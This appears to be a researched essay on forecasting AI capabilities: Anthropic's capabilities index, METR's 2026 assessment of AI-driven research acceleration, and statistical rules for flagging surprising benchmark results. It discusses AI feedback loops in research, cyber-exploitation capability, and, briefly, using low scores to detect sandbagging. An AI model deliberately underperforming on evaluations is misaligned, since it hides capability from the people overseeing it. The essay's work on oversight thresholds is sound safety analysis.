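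A forecast of METR's horizon therefore applies to well-specified tasks with automatic checks. Hacking often has that form, since an intruder either gets in or doesn't, so the longer benchmark horizon may be the relevant one for that danger. For automated research, a developer would also need to register a forecast of the workplace horizon, and decide in advance which employees' tasks count and who judges the results. A workplace horizon that jumped from 12 minutes to several hours in one release would deserve a review even if the benchmark horizon had followed its trend exactly.

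## Anthropic's capabilities index in 2026: a trend as the baseline

A single test stops being useful once models score near the top of it, as happened with SWE-bench Verified and METR's first task suites in 2026. A capabilities index combines many tests into one score, so harder tests can still measure progress after models near the top of older ones. Anthropic keeps such an index to check whether its models are improving faster than they used to. Its safety policy includes a threshold for the pace of progress, which is as close as any current policy comes to a rule about surprising results. But the baseline is a past trend, and Anthropic had not published a predicted score for its next model.

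### One scale for hundreds of tests

Anthropic adapted its index from Epoch AI's, which uses item response theory, the method by which exam boards compare students who took different papers. The method gives each model an ability and each benchmark a difficulty on the same scale. In its usual form, the expected score is

score = σ(a × (θ − d)),

where θ is the model's ability, d is the benchmark's difficulty, a is how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones, and σ is the S-shaped curve from the earlier forecasts. A model scores 50 percent on a benchmark whose difficulty equals its ability.

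If one benchmark has a difficulty of 130 and another 150, and a is 0.1 for both, a model with an ability of 140 should score 73 percent on the first and 27 percent on the second. The fitting procedure finds the abilities and difficulties that best match all the known scores, so no model needs a score on every benchmark.

The estimates are less reliable when a model scores near the top of a benchmark. A model with an ability of 170 scores 98.2 percent on the easier benchmark. If a grading bug lowers that score by one percentage point, the ability estimated from the benchmark falls by 4.5 points. For a model that scores 50 percent, the same bug lowers the estimate by only 0.4 points.

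Anthropic's version, the AECI, covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic says that few models and tests link its internal results to Epoch AI's public ones, so the two indices are not directly comparable. Most of the benchmarks were below Mythos Preview's level, which made its score more uncertain.

To measure the pace of progress, Anthropic takes each model's best configuration and drops any model that did not advance the company's own frontier. It plots the remaining scores by date, chooses a breakpoint, and fits one straight line to the scores before it and another to the scores after it. The slope ratio is the later slope divided by the earlier one, so a ratio of 2 means the index is rising twice as fast as before the breakpoint.

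### The doubling threshold

Under the policy in force in April 2026, a model could cross the threshold for automated research either by replacing Anthropic's entire research staff at competitive cost or by dramatically accelerating AI progress through automation, for example by doubling its pace. The system card paraphrases the second criterion as "compressing two years of AI R&D progress into one".

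The version that took effect in July is more specific. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, paraphrases it as requiring Anthropic to observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. It must also be plausible that AI caused the speedup, rather than faster growth in compute or other inputs.

The threshold includes a cause because Anthropic is worried about a feedback loop in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. Hiring many people or buying many more chips would also trigger a rule based on the overall pace alone. Anthropic therefore uses the index mainly to rule the loop out. It reasons that if progress has not sped up, AI cannot be speeding it up much, and if it has, someone has to find out why.

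The first half of that reasoning has a gap, because the index could keep rising at its old rate even if AI's help increased. Slower growth in hiring or compute could offset that help, and so could the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

### Mythos Preview, April 2026

Anthropic first applied the test to Mythos Preview. The company tried a breakpoint at each of the three preceding models and got slope ratios between 1.86 and 4.3. The lowest ratio comes from a break at Claude Opus 4.5. According to *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the jump, the index rose by 15.5 points per year before that model and 28.8 points per year after it.

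Only one new model was far from the old line, so the ratio depended heavily on how long a period the fit spread that model's extra points over. Anthropic later estimated that Mythos Preview was about 5.8 points above a line rising 13.6 points a year, or about five months ahead. The table shows the ratios that such a jump would produce if the earlier models were exactly on the line.

| Period measured | Points gained | Pace relative to the old line |
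|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 (February 2026) to Mythos Preview (April) | 8.1 | 3.6 |
| Opus 4.5 (November 2025) to Mythos Preview | 10.8 | 2.2 |
| Opus 4.5 to a model in November 2026, if the old pace resumes after the jump | 19.4 | 1.4 |

The jump is the same size in all three rows. The ratio of 3.6 is higher than the ratio of 1.4 only because its measurement stopped right after the jump.

To test its result, Anthropic removed groups of benchmarks and models to see whether the ratio held up. It also refitted the index at each past release date with only the data available then, in case every new model had looked like a break from the trend when it was new. The company called its choice of benchmarks the greatest source of uncertainty. It accepted that the trend had bent upward, but said it did not know whether the faster pace would continue.

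Anthropic gave four reasons for thinking that AI had not doubled the pace of progress. Its staff had traced the gains they could identify to human research, and the people involved said that the AI models of the time had not helped significantly. The company called this its most direct evidence, but also the hardest to substantiate in public. Anthropic also noted that the slope up to Mythos Preview reflects help from earlier models, so it is not evidence of what Mythos Preview will contribute. Staff reported that the model made them about four times as productive, but the company estimated that this would less than double the pace of progress. And when it followed up early claims that the model had made a major discovery by itself, it found that the model had contributed less than people had thought.

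The human-research explanation is believable, but outsiders can't check it, and Anthropic found it after seeing the jump. The second reason is sound, but if the index can only show the effects of earlier models, a feedback loop will have been running for some time before it shows up in the index.

Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview had not crossed the threshold, with less confidence than for any earlier model. Its main reason was that employees had used the model heavily and the company judged that it was not close to replacing them, rather than anything in the index. In a survey of 18 employees, one thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four thought there was a 50% chance that it could after three months of work on the surrounding tools.

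### Seven months ahead in one skill

The general index is a poor guide to any particular danger, such as the hacking ability that led Anthropic to restrict Mythos Preview. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) applied the same kind of analysis to about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, which mostly measure whether a model can exploit a known flaw. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90 percent interval: 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

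Some people had argued that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were about equally good. Epoch AI attributed much of the disagreement to some evaluators having tested an earlier checkpoint of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5. Others had compared the models on benchmarks where both scored near the maximum. A registered forecast would lead to similar disagreement unless it specified which checkpoint counts.

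Epoch AI had no unsaturated benchmark for finding new software flaws, so it had no trend to compare the model with. It looked at published vulnerabilities instead. Among 21 large organizations, the number of serious vulnerabilities was 142 percent above the 2025 average in April and 262 percent above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits to companies that used the model to check their software, so more searching could explain the rise. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a heavily audited data-transfer program whose maintainers had already used several AI scanners.

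Epoch AI concluded that the model was a major advance at exploiting flaws, but that its practical advantage at finding them was unclear. That advantage probably lay more in raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws matter. A developer that had registered forecasts for both skills could have graded only the forecast for exploiting flaws.

### Could a bigger training run explain it?

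Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, lists several possible causes of the jump. It could be a fluke, Anthropic could have caught up after lagging on the public index, or AI could have helped build the model. Anthropic could also have increased its training compute by an unusual amount, which would bring future progress forward without changing the long-run pace. Todd notes that Mythos Preview cost users about five times as much as earlier models, which suggests it is about five times as large. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos #3*, saw no trend break after allowing for the model's size and the time that had passed, although he thought the renewed ability to build larger models was effectively one.

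Kaplan said that most of 2026's Claude models used fewer than 10^26 operations. His remark weakens this explanation but doesn't rule it out, because he did not say whether Mythos Preview was one of them. If it was, and if it was five times as large as its predecessor and trained on the same amount of text, then the predecessor would have used less than 2 × 10^25 operations, slightly less than Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. That would be surprisingly little, though Kaplan says outsiders usually overestimate the company's compute.

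A trend plotted by date can't show whether Mythos Preview's jump came from a bigger training run or from new methods. A forecast from compute would have helped, because although compute has become a poor predictor across companies, Anthropic knew how much it had used. If the model had matched the forecast, the bigger run would have explained the jump, and if it had exceeded the forecast, the gap would have measured how much the new methods added.

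### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

On November 5, METR published a much closer assessment, which widened the dispute from one model to a whole year. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens.

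METR's access went well beyond what outsiders normally get. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, adds that Anthropic shared scores for unreleased models and told METR when each had become available to most employees, so METR could place them on the trend line by those dates. METR neither asked for nor received access to try the models.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The team was not unanimous, and it based the conclusion on more than the index.

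In METR's main analysis, the index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. This interval covers only the uncertainty in the models' scores. Under other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate was 1.4. METR suggested that this figure was lower because Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or because Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

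So the same data are compatible with anything from almost no acceleration to a near tripling. The top half of that range is more believable than the bottom half mostly because of evidence that METR saw and the public did not.

The new models did change the argument about April. If Mythos Preview had been a one-off jump and progress had then returned to its old pace, the index would have risen at about 1.4 times that pace over the year (last row of the table), but it rose faster. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that the public models alone could reasonably be read as showing a single step at Mythos Preview and no other change, but that the unreleased models rule this out. He adds that Anthropic's own estimate of the ratio was about 1.7 before METR included the latest models.

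A jump together with a smaller acceleration remains possible. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 redraw METR's graph in several ways. A step at Mythos Preview followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one also fitted the data quite well. dprkay suspects that the pace was about 1.5 times the old one for much of 2026 and only recently reached twice the old one. The graph has too few points, with error bars too wide, to show which version is right.

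### What caused it

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. dprkay wondered whether this claim covers a single large step at Mythos Preview or only the change in slope, and the published text is somewhat ambiguous. METR thought that factors other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the speed-up by October 2026. It called this estimate substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's employees had no consensus on it. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor.

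If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI accounts for 80 percent of the extra 0.9, AI alone would bring the pace to about 1.7 times the old one. The overall ratio would have to be 2.25 for AI alone to double the pace. Under the April wording, a reader could therefore reasonably say that AI had not yet doubled it. The July wording, as Cotra paraphrases it, requires the overall pace to double and AI only to be a plausible cause, so the same figures come very close to the threshold or cross it.

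Cotra, who works at METR but was not part of the project, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. She also calculated how much AI must be speeding up researchers' labor if she is right. Progress also comes from more training compute, so she estimates that better methods would have to arrive 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the overall rate. Finding those methods takes both labor and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, the speed of finding new methods rises with the square root of the speed-up in labor. Allowing for uncertainty about the size and cause of the acceleration, she gets a labor speed-up of 4 to 9 times. She raises this to perhaps 10 because ideas get harder to find as a company uses up the easy ones.

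In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees said that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast. Cotra finds the match striking. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, which is reasonable because staff answered with emoji.

Anthropic had done a similar calculation in April and got a very different result. It estimated that doubling the pace would take roughly ten times the productivity gain it had measured, which means about 40 times instead of 10. The gap comes from the assumed exponent. If the gain in labor is u, the speed of finding new methods is u^e, and these methods account for a share s of normal progress, then

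pace = (1 − s) + s × u^e.

Cotra's figures imply an s between one half and two thirds and an e of 0.5. With the same s, Anthropic's estimate implies an e of 0.25 to 0.3.

| Speed-up in labor | Pace with e = 0.5 | Pace with e of 0.25 to 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times (April survey) | 1.5 to 1.7 | 1.3 |
| 12 times (October poll) | 2.2 to 2.6 | 1.6 |
| 40 times | 3.7 to 4.6 | 2.0 |

The poll result therefore puts Anthropic above the threshold on one assumption and clearly below it on the other, even if every employee answered accurately. Nobody has measured the exponent e well. Anthropic could at least have registered a value for e in April, along with the pace it expected for a given survey answer. METR's 1.9 would then have been evidence about e. As things stand, a high index reading can be taken either as proof that AI is helping a great deal or as a sign of something else.

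### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic acknowledged in its public August risk report that AI had sped up its work significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but the company also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

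The public wording is hard to defend. The estimate of 1.97 is below 2, but the uncertainty is many times larger than the difference, and readers of the public version couldn't tell how close the figure was. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. By early November, according to Cotra, Anthropic was telling investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

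METR had raised related problems before. In May it criticized the research-automation section of Anthropic's February risk report, which covered models up to Claude Opus 4.6. That section relied on an employee survey, which METR thought was weak evidence because of its small sample, framing and coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR said the argument left out the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. It still agreed with the report that the risk was very low, but based this on other evidence, such as its own tests of the model.

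In May, METR accepted a conclusion that Anthropic had not adequately supported, and the conclusion METR published in November was one it could not fully support in public. METR says in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. METR could disclose that redactions existed and whether its findings depended on them. According to Bot Mutiny, the redacted material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

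Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who oversees the policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check. The commercial reason for the redactions may well be genuine, but readers have to trust METR's judgment on what they most need to know, whether the pace really doubled and why. METR also notes that it could lose future access if it criticizes redactions. Midway through the project, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion on it.

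### A late arrival

After METR's report came out, nostalgebraist offered another explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a comment thread begun that year. On Epoch AI's public index, the near-doubling of the pace in 2024 came from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models show no such change in 2024 but show one of about the same size in late 2025. That change is visible without any internal data.

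On this reading, each company sped up once. Anthropic's break would have come from large-scale reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, a year or so after OpenAI's. As nostalgebraist points out, the industry as a whole is not progressing four times as fast as it was before 2024, which one might expect if AI-driven acceleration had come on top of the earlier change. Nobody credited AI coding agents with the 2024 break, because the agents of the time were not good enough.

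The argument is good and fits several of METR's findings. It explains why the ratio falls to 1.4 when all developers are included, since progress had already sped up for most of the comparison models. It is also consistent with METR's view that factors other than AI played a large role in late 2025. According to Brinsa, METR also acknowledged that Anthropic's relatively slow stretch before late 2025 could make the later increase look larger than it is.

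It has two problems. First, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored ten points higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet with almost the same pretraining loss, so methods other than pretraining were already improving Anthropic's models before late 2025, though perhaps on a much smaller scale. Second, METR attributes most of the current speed-up to AI based on evidence that nostalgebraist has not seen, and outsiders can't tell whether that evidence is decisive or another set of interviews.

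If nostalgebraist is right, the result under Anthropic's policy also changes. The policy compares the current rate of progress with the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much. A speed-up from reinforcement learning would raise that earlier rate, so Anthropic would have to double the faster pace to cross the threshold.

### Choosing a past

Most of the disagreement since April has been about which past period to use as the baseline. METR compared the latest year with March 2024 to October 2025, while Cotra describes the comparison as one with the previous twelve months. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic is developing its systems about twice as quickly as it was a year ago. By METR's trend lines that can't be right, because the faster pace had already begun by November 2025. The policy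 specifies the fastest sustained rate, and nostalgebraist compares Anthropic with OpenAI. Each choice is defensible, but people made them after seeing the scores.

Anthropic did make forecasts. METR's list of the material it saw, which Mowshowitz quotes, includes "forecasts of a future model's metrics". The public can't check them against results, because Anthropic did not publish them and redacted the details from METR's report. Anthropic could have kept the details secret and still created a record by giving METR a dated forecast range and letting it announce later whether the score fell inside it.

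After Mythos Preview, Anthropic could easily have written such a forecast. If the jump came from specific advances by human researchers, as Anthropic believed, and those advances gave only a one-time gain, the index should have returned to its old slope and gained about 7 points in the next six months. At the pace Anthropic had measured since Opus 4.5, it would have gained about 14. The later models stayed close to the faster pace, at about 29 points a year according to dprkay. Had Anthropic forecast 7 points, it would have had to report a miss by October, and its explanation of April's jump would have looked incomplete.

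The miss would not have shown that AI was the cause, since nostalgebraist's explanation also predicts a steady rise along the faster line. A late gain from reinforcement learning should leave the slope where it is, while a feedback loop should steepen it further. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the coming year. At three times the old pace, the index would gain about 23 points in six months instead of 14. OpenAI offers another test, because nostalgebraist's explanation implies that it has already had its speed-up, while a feedback loop should give it a second.

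## How large a deviation should count as surprise

If Anthropic had forecast a gain of 7 points on its index and then measured 14, few people would have disputed that the forecast had failed. Most misses are smaller, so a developer that promises to review surprising results has to decide beforehand how large a miss counts as a surprise. That depends on how noisy the test is, how accurate the forecasting method has been, how many tests the developer runs, and how bad a needless review would be compared with a jump that nobody investigates.

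### Adding up the errors

Suppose a developer forecasts 60 percent on a test with 500 questions, and the model scores 72. Part of the 12-point gap may be luck. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions as a random draw from a much larger pool of possible questions. The standard error, which measures the typical size of the luck, is then

√(p(1 − p)/n),

where p is the share of right answers and n is the number of questions. At p = 0.6 and n = 500, it is 2.2 points.

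The forecast has errors of its own. Suppose the method has missed by 4 points on average in earlier trials, as the ladder of small models did. If such errors follow a normal distribution, their standard deviation is 1.25 times the average miss, or about 5 points. Independent errors add as squares, so the total is √(2.2² + 5²), or about 5.5 points. (This is slightly too large, because the earlier misses already include some luck.)

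A 95 percent interval extends 1.96 standard deviations on either side of the forecast, or about 11 points, so here it runs from 49 to 71. The score of 72 falls outside it, 2.2 standard deviations above the forecast, so the developer should review it. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about 3 percent of the time.

Most of the uncertainty comes from the forecast. Even with unlimited questions, the margin would only narrow from 10.7 points to 9.8. Short tests add more uncertainty. Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, has 89 tasks, which gives a standard error of 5.2 points at one attempt each. The margin then grows to 14 points, and a score of 72 is no longer surprising. The LessWrong post *terminal bench leaderboard rankings luck or skill* compared the 25 pairs of adjacent entries on that benchmark's leaderboard and found that 24 of the gaps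 were small enough to be noise.

A test with related questions is also noisier than one with the same number of independent questions. If 20 questions concern the same passage, a model that misreads the passage may miss all of them. For DROP, a reading test, Miller calculated a standard error of 1.34 points when allowing for this and 0.44 when not. If the 500 questions in the example were related to the same degree, the total standard deviation would be about 8 points, and 72 would again be an ordinary score.

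### Running the same test twice

A model can also get different scores on the same questions. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran three models in two scaffolds on all 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified, ten times for each setup. In each setup, the best and worst scores were between 2.2 and 6.0 points apart, and the standard deviation was 0.7 to 1.8 points. Setting the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its next token, to zero did not remove the spread. On one problem, two runs at temperature zero produced the same first 93 tokens. Then one run searched for a piece of code in a single file, while the other searched the whole directory, and only the second run solved the problem.

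Adding this spread to the 2.2 points would count it twice, because Miller's formula already covers luck both in which questions are on the test and in whether the model answers each one correctly. If the model's chances of answering correctly range evenly from 0 to 100% across the questions, luck in answering accounts for two thirds of the variance. On 500 questions, that luck alone gives a standard deviation of about 1.8 points, the top of the range that Bjarnason and colleagues measured.

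Repeated runs help a developer compare two models. At the typical spread of 1.5 points between runs, detecting a 2-point improvement takes about nine runs of each model, and detecting a 1-point improvement takes 36. Miller also recommends comparing models question by question, because models tend to get the same questions wrong and much of the noise cancels out. But repeated runs do little to help decide whether a result is a surprise, because the forecast error is far larger than the variation between runs.

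### Why a frontier run needs a wider interval

The standard deviation of 5 points applies only if the new forecast reaches no further than the earlier ones. The largest training runs usually go beyond anything the forecaster has tested. When a forecaster fits a straight line to small models, a small error in the slope becomes a large error far from the data. The standard deviation of the forecast is

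s × √(1 + 1/m + (x − x̄)²/D),

where s is the scatter of the small models around the line, m is their number, x is the logarithm of the planned model's compute, x̄ is the average for the small models, and D is the sum of their squared distances from that average.

Suppose five small models, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale from 10^22 to 10^24 operations, scatter around the line with a standard deviation of 3 points. The standard deviation of the forecast error is then 5.0 points at 10^25 operations, 6.6 at 10^26 and 8.3 at 10^27. Including sampling noise, the margin at 10^26 is about 14 points, so the score of 72 would not trigger a review. Five models are also too few to estimate the scatter well, and correcting for this with Student's t-distribution raises the margin to roughly 22 points.

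Even this assumes the line stays straight. Owen's forecasts for public models got worse beyond a tenfold increase in compute, and a new training method can change the slope. The developer's own past errors, from forecasts that extrapolated equally far, would be a better guide than the formula, but few developers will have made many such forecasts.

### Settings that move the score

Elicitation can change a score much more than any of these errors. According to the technical report *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), increasing the model's reasoning effort raised its score on a hard mathematics test from 25.3 to 65.6 percent. *Benchmarks as Software*, an audit of Terminal-Bench, found that switching scaffolds lowered the same OpenAI model's accuracy by up to 29.9 points, though a larger budget for each task closed the gap.

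Even hardware limits can change a score. In Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, the same Claude model scored 6 points higher on Terminal-Bench 2.0 with unlimited computing resources than under strict limits. Up to about three times the recommended resources, the increase helped mainly by preventing crashes. Beyond that, it let the model use approaches that would otherwise have run out of memory. On SWE-bench, five times as much memory added only 1.5 points.

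A developer could widen the interval to cover such choices, but this can make the forecast much less precise. If hardware differences could put the final score anywhere in a 6-point range, they add a standard deviation of 1.7 points, which hardly matters. A 40-point range for reasoning effort adds about 12 points, and the margin grows from 11 points to 25. Registering the settings and keeping them is much better.

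The registration should also state the version of the test. The Terminal-Bench audit found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks, and fixing them raised scores by up to 12 points. A developer that registered a forecast for the old version and ran the new one could get the 12-point surprise in the example without any change in the model.

Fixed test settings can also hide a surprise. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, budgets of 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt at a task, 10 to 1,000 times the usual limits, and let them submit answers repeatedly. The newer models usually scored higher at large budgets, solving harder tasks and solving them more reliably, so a small-budget test may understate each new generation by more than the last. A developer should therefore register two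 forecasts, one at the usual budget and one at a budget large enough that the scores of earlier models had stopped rising. McFadyen and colleagues, most of whom work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, recommend reporting the whole curve of scores against budget.

### Twenty tests at once

A 95 percent interval leaves a 2.5 percent chance of a false alarm on the high side. If a developer runs 20 independent tests, the chance of at least one such alarm is 1 − 0.975^20, or about 40 percent. Running the 20 tests at each of five checkpoints would raise it to about 92 percent if the results were also independent across checkpoints.

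The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the acceptable rate by the number of tests. With 20 tests, each is allowed a rate of 0.125 percent, which corresponds to 3.0 standard deviations instead of 1.96. The margin in the example grows from 11 points to 16.5, and the score of 72 no longer triggers a review. The software library *evalci* (2026) includes such corrections for comparing many models on many benchmarks.

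The developer could instead keep the narrower intervals and start a review only when three or more results exceed their intervals. Among 20 independent tests, the chance of this happening by luck is only 1.3 percent.

Like the checkpoints of a single training run, real benchmarks are not independent. The table shows the effect of a correlation of 0.5 between the forecast errors on every pair of tests.

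| Chance of a false alarm, 20 tests | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one score above its interval | 40% | 21% |
| Three or more scores above their intervals | 1.3% | 6% |

Correlation between the scores makes the Bonferroni correction stricter than necessary, because the 20 tests are equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones. But it makes the counting rule much too lenient, because a single mistaken assumption can push three scores past the threshold together.

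How surprising an average deviation is also depends on the correlation between forecast errors. If 20 scores exceed their forecasts by 0.7 standard deviations on average, that average is more than 3 times its own standard deviation when the errors are independent, but about 1 times when their correlation is 0.5. A developer can estimate the correlation only from past forecasts, which is a good reason to keep records of ordinary results as well as surprising ones.

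### When no score can be a surprise

If the forecast is 95 percent and the standard deviation is 5 points, a perfect score is only 1 standard deviation above the forecast. With this much error, a high score can't trigger a review if the forecast is above about 90 percent. A log-odds scale gives the interval a more sensible shape, but whether a high score counts as a surprise then depends on a handful of questions, some of which may be faulty. A very low score would still be a surprise, so the test can help detect sandbagging or a broken setup.

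When scores are high, the developer should forecast a measure that still has room to rise, such as reliability, which counts a problem only if the model solves it in all five attempts. If all the problems are equally hard and the attempts are independent, a model that solves 97 percent of them on one attempt solves 86 percent five times in a row, and a model at 99 percent solves 95 percent, so a 2-point gap becomes a 9-point gap. In Bjarnason and colleagues' data, one model solved 63.5 percent of problems on an average attempt but only 49.1 percent in all five.

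The developer can also forecast how much effort the model will need. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) asked models to plan machine learning experiments, had a separate, fixed model write the code, and compared the planning models with 24 human experts. Claude Opus 5.5's final results were only 13 percent better than those of the older Opus 4.8, but it was 2.7 times as efficient by the study's compute multiplier, which compares how much computing the best expert and the model need to reach the same result.

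Finally, the developer should name a harder test in advance and say when it will switch, because test makers change benchmarks on their own schedule. Terminal-Bench 4.0, for example, dropped saturated tasks and adjusted time and memory limits, so forecasts fitted to earlier versions don't apply to it.

### Three rules for trends

A developer that uses a trend as its baseline needs a rule for deciding when the trend has broken. Three published studies offer one.

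In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) introduced the method behind Epoch AI's index and tested how quickly it would reveal an acceleration. They simulated models whose abilities rose steadily and then, from a certain date, twice as fast. Their detector fits two connected straight lines, choosing the break date that fits best, and flags an acceleration if the later slope is at least twice the earlier one. With moderate noise, it detected the change two to three months after it began.

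Noise affected detection time more than any other factor in the simulations. Raising it eightfold made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. Detection was 27 percent faster when all the models sped up than when only a quarter of them did. The size of the acceleration made little difference.

Ho and colleagues also ran the detector on simulated data with no acceleration. It raised a false alarm in 38 percent of cases on average, ranging from 14 to 54 percent depending on the noise and the length of the record. Some of the quick detections may therefore be partly luck, since a detector that often flags nonexistent doublings will sometimes flag a real one early by chance. Ho and colleagues recommend using it alongside other evidence to flag possible accelerations for further investigation.

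On real data, the detector estimated the April 2024 speed-up at 1.95 times the earlier slope, just below its threshold of 2, so it did not raise an alarm. Even if the pace really doubles, an unbiased estimate of the ratio will fall below 2 about half the time. A developer that wants to catch doublings reliably has to set the threshold lower, perhaps at 1.5, and accept more false alarms.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule that all AI companies could share. The rule compares a company's newest leading model with one released at least three months earlier and calculates the gain per year on a capabilities index. The new model crosses the threshold if this pace is at least five times the company's pace in a fixed past period.

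The factor of five comes from OpenAI's policy, which describes a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the usual time, sustained for several months. Anthropic's policy describes a doubled pace, which the researchers take to mean over a year. They point out that the two amount to the same extra progress, since a year at double pace and three months at five times the pace each add 12 months beyond the trend.

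The past period has to stay fixed because a baseline that moves forward can hide a steady acceleration. Suppose an index rises by 10 points one year, then by 15, 22.5 and 34. Each year's progress is 1.5 times as fast as the year before, so a company watching for a doubling would never see one. Compared with the original 10 points, the pace is 2.25 times as fast in the third year and 3.4 times as fast in the fourth. However, every model will eventually exceed a fixed baseline, and the company should then set a new one openly, on a stated date.

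Mythos Preview does not count as a surprise under this rule. With a past pace of 16 points a year, the ratio is 2.7 measured from Claude Opus 4.5 and 3.3 from Opus 4.6, both well below the threshold of 5.

I think the rule has a serious gap, though.

A company whose pace permanently doubled would never cross the threshold, because the ratio would stay at 2. The rule would therefore miss the kind of change that METR found at Anthropic. A threshold that fell as the period grew longer would fix this. If the rule still required 12 months of extra progress, the required ratio over m months would be 1 + 12/m, which is 5 over three months, 3 over six and 2 over a year. Mythos Preview would still fall below the threshold, with about seven months of extra progress. At 1.9 times the old pace for a year, Anthropic would have gained about eleven months.

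Jaffe and Sherburn used a Chow test, a standard way to check whether two lines fit data better than one. With N models, it calculates

F = ((S₁ − S₂)/2) / (S₂/(N − 4)),

where S₁ is the sum of squared errors around a single line and S₂ is the sum around two separate lines. The team calculated F for a break at every model's release date that left at least three models on each side, and took the largest value. Trying many dates is another case of running many tests at once, because the largest of several F values will be high even without a break. To allow for this, the team generated 3,000 artificial series with no break and ran the same search on each.

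The largest F was 26.5, at the release of GPT-5.2 on December 11, 2025, and fewer than one in 1,000 artificial series had an F that large. Models' compute multiplier doubled every 14 months before that date and every 3.0 months after it (95 percent interval 1.7 to 5.0). The date of the break is less certain than its existence, since when the team resampled its data, the break fell on December 11 in 48 percent of resamples and at a nearby release in most others.

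This method protects best against false alarms of the three, but it is slow because it needs three models on each side of a break. It could not have identified a break in December 2025 until at least March 2026. The result also depends on the measure. The same search on the same runs found no significant break in the quality of the final results (p = 0.12). A developer that chose between the two measures after seeing the results could report either a sharp acceleration or none.

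### What a mistake costs

The usual 95 percent interval has no special claim to be the right one. A developer should set its threshold by weighing needless reviews against missed jumps. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a new model has made a real jump of 15 points on some test. The errors have a standard deviation of 5.5 points, as before. Let R be the cost of a needless review and M the cost of a missed jump. The deviation at which a review becomes worthwhile is

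δ/2 + (σ²/δ) × ln((1 − q)R/(qM)),

where δ is the size of the jump, σ is the standard deviation and q is the probability of a jump.

| Cost of a missed jump, compared with a needless review | Review above | False alarms | Missed jumps |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 11.9 points | 1.5% | 28% |
| 10 times as much | 7.3 points | 9% | 8% |
| 100 times as much | 2.7 points | 31% | 1% |

The 95 percent margin of 10.7 points is right only if missing a jump is less than twice as bad as a needless review. That ratio seems far too low for a model that might help people attack power grids. The Bonferroni margin of 16.5 points would miss a 15-point jump on a single test about six times in ten.

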